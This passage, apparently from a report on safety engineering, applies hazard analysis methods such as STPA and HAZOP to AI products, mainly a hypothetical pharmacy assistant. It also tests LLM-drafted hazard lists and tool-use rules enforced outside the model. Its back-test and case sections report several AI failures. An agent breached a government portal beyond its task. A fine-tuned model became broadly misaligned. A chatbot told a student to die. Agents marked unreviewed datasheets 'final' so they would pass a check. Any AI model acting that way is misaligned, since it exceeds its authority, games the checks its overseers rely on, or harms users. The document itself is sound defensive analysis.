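STPA gives analysts more structure, but its results vary too. In one trial, three groups of participants tried STPA and two newer methods, then repeated their own analyses on a second occasion. Participants found the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability.

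One likely cause is that analysts draw different control diagrams. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) reports that fixed steps for drawing the diagram helped the researchers, although they did not test this with several analysts. A team that used STPA on cooperatively driving cars had more trouble with the later search for causes. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that the completeness of this search depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, a criticism that people also make of older methods.

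Disagreement between analysts can be useful if someone combines their results. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that their method achieved high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses, meaning that the pooled results closely matched the risks the method ought to find. This is an argument for having two small teams at the pharmacy chain work separately and then merge their lists.

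### Two methods on the same system

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) examines a service similar to the pharmacy assistant, in which pharmacists in north central London monitor patients who take warfarin. One group of staff analysed the service with SWIFT (Structured What If Technique), in which a facilitator goes through each step and asks what would happen if it went wrong. Another group used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked from the same task diagram with the same facilitators.

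| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Matched in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly because one entry could correspond to two in the other list. Twelve of the risks selected for further analysis in the HFMEA had its highest rating, and none of them had a full match in the SWIFT list. Seven had no match at all, including failure to make sure that the patient understands a new dose.

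Both groups also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major weakness, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. The task diagram covered only what the service controlled directly, so it mostly left out the most serious risks, which arose when patients moved between services. Two methods can therefore miss the same hazard because both started from the same diagram.

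The design can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the time they had. A rough comparison with Shebl's results suggests that the people may matter more. If partial matches count as half, HFMEA found 37% of the SWIFT risks, and SWIFT found 32% of the HFMEA risks. Shebl's two teams used the same method, and each found 34% of the other's failures. The studies covered different services and matched entries differently, but their results show no sign that changing the method added much to the disagreement between teams.

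*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had a better balanced design. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA, applying each technique to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance). The researchers counted the software safety requirements each technique produced.

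| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and took about a quarter longer than FMEA. This is a good result for STPA, but "recall" is a misleading name for the first row. Recall is normally the proportion of all existing items that a method finds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements each technique produced by the total from all three, so a requirement that all three missed could not lower any technique's score.

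The three recall figures also add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if no two techniques produced the same requirement, which is unlikely, or if the total counted duplicates separately. In either case, the figures measure each list's length relative to the others, not its completeness. The second row may favour STPA slightly, because the researchers based their types partly on a classification by Leveson, who invented the method.

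Another approach is to compare each list with a benchmark prepared by experts. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, did this for four methods, including STPA and FRAM. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks (the highest hit rate) and had the second lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst applied each method, so differences in the analysts' skill may explain the results. Any entry missing from the benchmark also counted as a false alarm, even though it could be a real hazard that the experts missed.

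### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many hazards two teams have both missed.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards in the pharmacy assistant, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A has found 20 of team B's 30 hazards, or two-thirds. If it has also found two-thirds of all the hazards there are, the total is

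40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about ten remain.

The calculation assumes that the hazards team B found were no easier for team A to find than any others. This is unlikely if the teams think alike. Suppose there are really 100 hazards, of which team A finds 40 and team B finds 30. If the teams' findings are independent, the expected overlap is 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 hazards, and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. But if both teams consist of pharmacists who think first of doses and interactions, they could easily both find 20 of the same hazards. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Since the teams found 50 different hazards between them, the chain would conclude that 10 remain when there are actually 50.

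The estimate can also be too high. If team A consists of pharmacists and team B of engineers, they may have only six hazards in common, which gives an estimate of 200. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep looking for hazards, although a large overlap is weak evidence that few remain.

Splitting and merging hazards causes a different problem. The estimated number of remaining hazards equals the number that only team A found, times the number that only team B found, divided by the number they share. In the first example this is

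20 × 10 / 20 = 10.

The estimate of remaining hazards depends on how specific the shared hazards are, even when nobody has discovered or forgotten any. If someone splits each of the 20 shared hazards into two more specific ones, so that "wrong dose" becomes "dose too high" and "dose too low", there are 40 shared hazards and the estimate falls to five. If someone instead merges the 20 into ten broader ones, the estimate rises to 20.

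"Wrong dose" could be one hazard or several thousand, depending on whether the analyst lists each medicine separately. Unlike the fish in a lake, the hazards of an open-ended system therefore have no fixed total to estimate until someone decides how specific an entry should be. Both teams need to agree on a rule for this before they start.

Potts and colleagues had this difficulty with real data. They used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, counted partial matches as half, and estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks. The two workshops had found about 110 of them. If we repeat the calculation with partial matches counted as full matches, the estimate falls to about 150, and if we ignore them, it rises to about 260. Two researchers compared the lists independently and at first agreed only moderately about which risks matched.

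None of these estimates accounts for both groups using the same diagram. The diagram made communication with family doctors hard for both groups to find, so the estimate of 190 may well be too low even if every match is correct.

### Comparing lists with recorded incidents

Records of actual harm seem to be a firmer test, because they do not depend on what another team imagined. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

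Missing seven omitted doses is a serious weakness, particularly because these incidents had happened before the teams met. A HAZOP leader who applied NO to "dose" would have raised the subject within minutes. But the result also depends on how strictly someone matches the incidents to the teams' entries. Shebl's thesis shows that the first team had listed "no dose given at all" as a possible effect of unclear changes to a drug chart, but not as a failure in its own right.

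Incident reports are incomplete too. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records, and another in which spontaneous reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. A hazard with no matching report may therefore be imaginary, rare, well controlled or unreported. Matching an incident to a hazard also takes judgement, because investigators must first decide what caused the incident. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared three methods for identifying causes and found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own results.

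For AI, the closest large-scale equivalents compare incidents with general lists of risks, not with a hazard analysis of one product. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. It compares these with 967 risks from research frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. The table gives four of the paper's seven categories.

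| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote little about malicious use, although it accounted for more than a fifth of incidents. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest that both groups struggle to anticipate such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

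However, these percentages measure how much attention each type of harm receives rather than how fully the entries cover it, because one well-written entry on fraud could cover hundreds of incidents and a hundred entries on bias might all describe the same problem. News reports also underrepresent harms that develop slowly, so the researchers may be right to write more about overreliance than the incidents seem to justify.

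Some entries are vague. For example, one developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a model that makes videos. This could count as predicting the deepfake videos that scammers used to steal from immigrants in Canada, but Rao and colleagues point out that the entry is too broad to help anyone prevent them.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much vagueness can affect the score. It compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors, sorting both into 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

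The share of missed incidents depends on how broad the categories are. It is 50% with 24 categories, 42% with seven, and 26% if a company gets credit for having mentioned any kind of AI harm. The companies' filings are the same in each case, so the drop comes only from accepting vaguer matches.

Companies write these filings for investors, not as hazard analyses, and have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may therefore have known about a missing risk and thought it too small to mention. This could partly explain why the filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

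The choice of list can also make a test circular. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) compares how researchers built existing lists of AI risks and harms. Some relied on literature reviews, while others sorted recorded incidents, in one case about 100 from the AI Incident Database. A list built from a database's incidents should do well when tested against that database, but this is weak evidence of how it would do with next year's incidents.

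### A back-test on four AI failures

We can also ask what the methods in the earlier sections would have found if someone had used them before a known failure. The back-test below is our own, and hindsight may bias it because we knew what had gone wrong before we wrote the entries. To limit this bias, we start each analysis from a one-sentence statement of the system's purpose. An entry passes if an engineer could design a test or safeguard from it.

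| Failure | Misuse case | Guide words | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots gave wrong voting information | A voter relies on an old deadline and misses the election | LATE information: the answer gives a rule that has since changed | The chatbot gives a deadline when the state has changed it since the chatbot's last update |
| An AI agent breached a government portal | An agent gets into a system without permission | AS WELL AS destination: the agent contacts systems that its task does not require | The agent sends a command to an outside system when the owner has not authorised it |
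| Training on flawed code led to broad misbehaviour | Someone trains a model to write code that is easy to attack | AS WELL AS coding: the training also changes other behaviour | The developer releases the model when it has tested only the model's code |
| A chatbot told a student to die | A user tricks the chatbot into writing abuse | REVERSE help: the reply urges the user to come to harm | The chatbot sends a reply when the reply tells the user to die |

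NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about the practical details of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

All three methods pass here. The guide word LATE leads to much the same safeguard as it did for the pharmacy's leaflets, which is to check a current official source before answering. But at least one company, Anthropic, had evidently thought of this hazard without needing the methods, since it responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test. The nonprofit that commissioned the test said it got comparable results on Claude's ordinary website.

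An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from Information Age, reports that the government did not find out until September. An analyst would have had no reason to think of Medicare in particular, but the general description "The agent contacts systems that its task does not require" is enough to suggest a list of permitted addresses, which would protect a health portal as well as it would any other system.

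The misuse case is weaker because it gives the outcome but no steps. A developer listing the assets to protect could also easily leave out a foreign government's portal.

Another advantage of STPA here is that the analyst can include the owners of outside systems in the control diagram. The analysis would then have another entry, "The developer tells the owner too late that an agent has entered the owner's system." This entry describes the three months of silence, which the other two methods would probably not reveal unless someone had already thought of reporting as part of the system.

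The third failure comes from an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) that further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice about subjects unrelated to code and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice.

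A misuse case fails this test because it is based on the attacker's plan. It would lead the developer to look for flawed code, which is what the training examples contained, rather than hostile remarks about humanity. The other two entries pass because both suggest testing the model's general behaviour after any narrow training.

But we doubt that anyone would have written these entries. A HAZOP team would have had to choose "range of behaviour affected" as an attribute of the training, and an STPA analyst would have had to doubt that tests of code were enough. Both steps seem natural only after reading the results. The entries also contain no explanation of why flawed code should make a model hostile, so a team with limited time could reasonably have ranked them near the bottom of its list.

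The last failure, one of Allmendinger and colleagues' examples, occurred in November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Guide words and STPA both lead to an entry that an engineer could use, for instance by training a filter to block replies that encourage self-harm. The misuse case directs attention to the user's behavior, which is the wrong place to look if the student did nothing to provoke the reply. An analyst could treat the student as an inadvertent misuser, but would have no mistaken step to describe.

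Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the relevant type of risk to investors both before and after it. A risk type can include many different replies, so that disclosure would have been much less useful to an engineer than either of the two entries above.

By our standard, nine of the twelve entries pass, or seven if we leave out the two for narrow training. The three that fail are all misuse cases, partly because no incident in the sample is known to have involved a hostile user. Fraud and other malicious uses are common in the AI Incident Database, and misuse cases would probably have done better on a sample that included them.

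A score of seven or nine out of twelve is also too generous because the table contains only the entries that turned out to matter. A back-test that counts only hits favours longer lists. A full HAZOP of a chatbot could produce hundreds of deviations, and a team would have had to notice the right one among them.

It will also favour a vaguer list. The guide word OTHER THAN, applied to a chatbot's whole reply, covers both the wrong deadlines and the message to the student. Two of the six general scenarios by Charnetzki and Pomales also cover them, one about poor output that nobody notices and the other about unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt. In their example of a tool for business analysts, they rated the second scenario low for both likelihood and impact. That rating may be right for such a tool, but it shows that a general scenario can match a serious failure without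 giving anyone a reason to prevent it.

The pharmacy chain could run a fairer test by finalizing its hazard list before launch and asking two outsiders to independently match the list to every incident in the following year. An entry would count only if the chain had already built a test or safeguard from it, so nobody could claim credit for a vague warning. The chain would also publish the number of entries and the number of matches.

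Even this test would miss some harm. A customer who has a serious bleed after taking ibuprofen with warfarin may never connect the bleed with a warning the assistant left out. The chain could find some of these cases by checking a random sample of answers against customers' records, whether or not anyone has complained.

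## Hazard lists drafted by language models

A HAZOP team would need 27.5 hours for the 330 deviations in one exchange with the pharmacy assistant, and would have to repeat part of the study after every model update. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a workflow that drafts about 200 worksheet rows for a chemical process in 20 minutes. At that rate, 330 rows would take 33 minutes. The pharmacy chain would still need to know how many rows were right and what they left out.

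### Drafting and checking

Usually, a model proposes losses, deviations or unsafe control actions, and people decide which to keep. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, simply asking a chatbot to list hazards doesn't work well because the answers often have an inconsistent structure and are hard to trace.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the losses, hazards and control diagram to engineers. The model drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, which require the most writing, and an engineer discards the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. A small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command, and 320 loss scenarios.

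Checking a model's draft is easy to postpone. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents wrote a HAZOP of an ammonia plant, covering 16 nodes and 72 scenarios. Every entry was correctly marked "proposed", as no HAZOP team had met to review any of them. But a reviewer found that the project's equipment datasheets were marked "final", which let them pass an automatic check. The project's own rules required a datasheet to stay a draft until someone had checked it.

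### How good the drafts are

Qi et al. (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt at STPA with ChatGPT and found the results unreliable without human intervention. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had more success two years later with GPT-4o. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's brakes. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios both correct and useful.

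These scores are probably too high. The example came from the *STPA Handbook*, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. The prompt also included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the loss scenarios concerned those hazards. The example was about an aircraft's brakes, but in one of these scenarios a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful.

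In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same plant diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, then compared the models' draft worksheets with an expert's. These models are older than the publication date suggests. All four models' worksheets closely resembled the expert's, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would be valid at those rates.

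Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini (versions from 2025 or earlier) carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Neither chatbot applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious weakness when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

The most recent large test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), used newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its 3,000 cases come from the car industry and are all about a car that accelerates when it should not. Each case describes a situation, including details such as the type of road, the weather and the speed of nearby vehicles. The model must describe the hazardous event, its consequences and the people at risk. It then rates how often the situation arises, how severe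 the injuries could be and how easily the driver could avoid them. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level.

The nine models did well at naming the people at risk but badly at explaining how the harm comes about. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.97 out of 1 for the people, 0.63 for the physical consequences and 0.20 for the causal chain, which no model exceeded. In one case the engineers wrote that the car was going downhill, but the model described a straight urban road. The scenario printed with this example does not mention a slope, so the low scores may partly reflect details the models never received.

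The models did worse at assigning safety levels. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules, such as treating any danger to a pedestrian as the highest severity, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly put 41% of cases in the lowest category, which needs no special safety measures, up from 15%.

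SAFARI cannot measure how complete a model's hazard list would be, because every case specifies the malfunction in advance. A model could do well on all 3,000 cases without being able to identify a malfunction such as unintended acceleration on its own.

There is some evidence that models are better at suggesting hazards than at judging them. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier and colleagues, 2025), product safety professionals rated ChatGPT's work on six consumer products and generally found it better at open-ended tasks, such as brainstorming ways a product could fail. The pharmacy chain could reasonably ask a model for more deviations, but it should be much more reluctant to let the model decide which ones matter.

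### A trail recommender

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want developers to use STPA for ordinary machine learning products, including ones that seem harmless. Their example is an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. GPT-4o helped with most of the work:

1. It suggested people and groups with a stake in the product, including indirect ones such as local businesses. The researchers' list had 20.
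2. It turned what each of them values into losses, 145 in total.
3. It listed 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses, in a few minutes and for less than $2.
4. It merged similar hazards under human supervision until 50 remained.
5. It suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard they explored.

The original assistant had few controls to analyse, so the researchers used the hazards to design some. They then applied STPA to the new design and found that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard they had added for monitoring the assistant. Their solution included automatic alerts and a monthly check-in with the operator.

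The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of the hazards without this process, including that the assistant might recommend trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". But they chose three other hazards to design safeguards for: poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. This was only an illustration, so the choice may not reflect their priorities. Still, even the hazard most likely to kill a hiker can be listed and then taken no further.

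Fifty hazards is also at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They did not compare their analysis with one by a team working without a model, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-4o added.

### STPA of the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself be hazardous if engineers rely on the results. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) used STPA to study this use of language models, and in July 2026 *Who Analyses the Analyser?* had a tool analyse its own design. The Iowa State researchers describe several hazards:

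- The tool calls the model without recording the call, so nobody can trace an entry back to its prompt.
- The tool attributes two parts of an analysis to different versions of the model.
- The tool's standing instructions change between runs.
- Someone emails a report that still contains known errors.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system to steer the analysis.

The tool guards well against skipped entries. An ordinary program creates a slot for each type of unsafe control action for every command, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. But the model also draws up the control structure, so if it lists few commands, the program creates few slots. On three hardware systems, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183, although both may have filled every slot.

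Results can also vary between runs of the same model. When the tool analysed itself, Claude Sonnet 4 found an average of about 253 unsafe control actions over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash found exactly 128 each time, but this consistency is not very reassuring because a model can miss the same actions every time.

In an early run, the tool seemed to cover all the hazards specific to AI tools only when it had the strictest instructions. The researchers reported that this pattern disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. They had no analysis by human experts to compare with the tool's, so they could not estimate how many hazards every model had missed.

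### Shared blind spots

The main objection to using a model to analyse a model is that both may have the same blind spots. Suppose the pharmacy assistant does not recognise "a bit puffy" as a possible sign of an allergic reaction. If the chain asks the same model how customers might describe such a reaction, it could omit that phrase for the same reason, and the hazard list would leave out a case in which the assistant is dangerous.

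A model from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models to see how often both accepted the same false claim. If the two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both err is

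p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The models' verdicts were read from their internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly.

The formula also applies to hazard lists if an "error" means missing a hazard. If two models each miss 30% of the hazards, the share that both miss is 16.6% at a correlation of 0.36 and 14.5% at 0.26. If each misses only 20%, that share is 9.8% even at the higher correlation. On these figures, the chain would gain more from better models than from more varied ones.

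Listing hazards is more open-ended than judging claims, and the evidence on whether models give similar answers to open-ended questions is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models converge on similar ideas when a question has no single right answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reply that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that different prompts can make the answers more varied. They do not settle whether the convergence is real.

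Defenders of model-drafted lists can point out that people miss hazards too. Shebl's two hospital teams each missed 33 failures that the other found. Models can also search more widely and repeat the work more often than human teams can. A team would need nearly 200 years to work through the 4.9 million pairs of deviations in a ten-exchange conversation, but a hundred copies of Liang and Sin's workflow could write them all up in three and a half days.

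This is a good answer to the concern about writing, but someone still has to read the results. A pharmacist who spent ten seconds on each pair would need six and a half years of full-time work to review them all. The chain could use a model to choose which pairs the pharmacist sees, but a model that ranks risks as badly as those in SAFARI might discard the double dose of ibuprofen.

Using the same model twice may also be less useful than using two different models. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may have just been a better reviewer.

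People who check a model's hazard list can also miss the hazards that the model missed. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reviewers spend most of their time verifying what is in the draft and come to doubt any hazard that is not. In Siddique's hypothetical example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards, but a person who starts from a model's draft ends up with only 68%. These figures depend on the assumption that the reviewer would find fewer than 9% of the hazards missing from the draft. Siddique suggests that people write their own list before they see the model's, which takes so little effort that it is worth trying even without measured evidence.

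### An experiment to settle the question

Song's design could be adapted to separate shared blind spots from differences in ability. The pharmacy chain would build two versions of its assistant, one on model A and one on model B. Each model would analyse both versions 20 times, and teams of pharmacists and engineers would analyse them without a model. After everyone had submitted their lists, other pharmacists would run several thousand test conversations with each version and record the harmful answers, which would serve as the answer key in place of anyone's list.

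If models share blind spots with the products built on them, each model should miss more of the failures in its own version than the other model does. If A is just the weaker analyst, it should miss more failures in both versions. This comparison would not reveal blind spots common to all models, but they would appear as failures that the human teams predicted and neither model found in 20 attempts.

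If the defenders are right, the models' combined lists will instead keep improving with each run and eventually cover more failures than the teams' lists. To stop longer lists from winning by length alone, the chain would give a pharmacist the same number of hours with each list to choose 50 entries that deserve a safeguard, and only those would count. Two further teams could test Siddique's concern. One would see a model's draft at the start, and the other would see it only after finishing its own list.

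## From a hazard list to an enforced constraint

Suppose the chain's pharmacists have chosen the 50 hazards that most deserve a safeguard. Each safeguard is still only a sentence, such as "The assistant shall not place an order that the customer has not confirmed." Someone has to build something that enforces it and check that it still holds after launch. Both jobs are usually harder for a prohibition than for an ordinary requirement.

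### Why guides advise against "not"

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) tells writers to avoid the word "not" because it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time, and because there are a great many things a system should not do. The summary sheet, *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), also warns against "never" and other absolutes.

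INCOSE recommends rewording prohibitions as positive statements, but this can change what they allow. In one example, "The system shall not fail" becomes a requirement for at least 95% availability, which allows about 18 days of downtime a year. That might be acceptable for a loyalty points page, but a pharmacy would not accept 5% of morphine orders going unconfirmed.

Another of INCOSE's rewrites replaces "shall not contain mercury" with a limit on how much mercury people who touch the product are exposed to over eight hours. The new requirement is better because nobody can measure mercury precisely enough to prove that a product contains none, whereas the exposure limit is measurable. It is also closer to the harm, just as "the customer notices the warning" was closer to the harm than "the answer warns of it".

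A rewrite that changes only the wording, and forbids the same behaviour as before, makes the requirement no easier to verify.

Hazard analysis starts from states to avoid, so inverting a hazard gives a "must not". INCOSE still asks for misuse cases and loss scenarios before anyone calls a set of requirements complete, and it accepts "not" where someone can verify it unambiguously, as in "shall not be red" with the shades of red defined. The rule about unconfirmed orders would probably qualify, since a program can check each order for a confirmation. "The assistant shall not omit a warning that applies" would not qualify, because two pharmacists could disagree about which warnings apply.

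INCOSE also suggests an "else" clause for conditions that nobody has specified. For example, the chain could write "If the prescription is current, a refill is due and the customer has confirmed, place the order; else pass the request to a pharmacist." The clause covers problems no analyst has thought of, as long as they make one of the three conditions false. It works because an order has only a few conditions to check. A similar clause for answers would need a list of the conditions that make an answer safe.

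### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a team runs 10,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003.

If the true rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than one in 20 such test runs would be free of failures. The test is consistent with any rate from zero to 3 in 10,000, which means an average of up to 300 failures a day for a service with a million daily conversations, and up to three for a pharmacy chain with 10,000.

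An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing the test. At a million conversations a day, it would fail about 100 times daily.

More tests lower the bound slowly. It is roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure, so the team would need three million of them to bring it down to one failure a day at a million conversations a day. A program could check three million orders for confirmations overnight, but a pharmacist reading each answer for missing warnings, at a minute per answer, would need about 25 years of full-time work. The team would also have to repeat the tests after each model update, because the old results are about a different system.

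The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A hundred wordings of one question about warfarin provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated questions. Customers may also write in ways that the testers did not, such as by mixing two languages.

A determined misuser makes the second assumption false. Suppose ten unusual phrasings always get past the assistant's safeguards. A random test will almost certainly miss them, so the measured failure rate will be close to zero, but someone who finds one can use it every time and post it on a forum. Even without a reliable phrasing, a misuser with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt can have a program try 10,000 times, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

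Standard risk calculations multiply the frequency of each harmful event by its consequences and add up the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that this is impractical for products built on language models, because adversaries adapt and nobody can list all the harmful events. They recommend design strategies that don't depend on knowing the probabilities, such as several different filters in a row, barriers between users and sensitive data, and systems that hand over to a person when something unusual happens. Similarly, engineers build lifts with a margin of safety because they can't know exactly how people will load them.

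### Rules enforced outside the model

One such design is a separate program that checks each of the model's requests to use a tool. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to turn an STPA-style analysis into rules that such a program can enforce.

The paper's example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon tomorrow, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. There was no attacker, and every tool worked as intended.

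The researchers derive their rules as follows:

1. They list the people affected, who are the user and the other people invited to events.
2. They list what these people value and invert it to get losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update.
3. They look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
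4. They decide which losses matter enough to address and write requirements. Emails must contain only essential details of the event unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone else invited about a change.
5. They turn the requirements into specifications that a program can check. Details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, information derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Each update must also be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

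The fifth step matters most for enforcement because a program can compare a list of recipients with a list of attendees, whereas deciding what counts as "essential details" takes judgement.

The program then treats each action or flow of data in one of four ways:

| Tier | What the program does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always refuses | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires | An email to each attendee after an update |
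| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The user has to answer a question only when a decision could lead to a real loss. This is sensible because people who get too many confirmation requests start to approve them automatically.

The program also needs to know which data are private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that currently makes this information optional. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how trustworthy its output is. If an event's title is labeled "private", the program can keep the title from reaching any tool that sends data outside. If the label is "unsure", the program can ask the user.

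To test the idea, the researchers described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for checking designs with logic. Alloy's analyser quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when the rules were left out, and found none when they were included. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the attendees. The analyser covered every sequence up to a fixed length, which is a much stronger check than sampling 10,000 conversations. However, it checked only a description of the system, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's requests.

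The two specifications can also conflict. The meeting moved to 3 p.m. because of the private appointment, so strictly speaking the new time derives from private information. One rule then requires an email about the new time and the other forbids it. The user could resolve this by agreeing to share the time, which the researchers' design allows. But someone has to notice the conflict and decide which information the user's consent covers.

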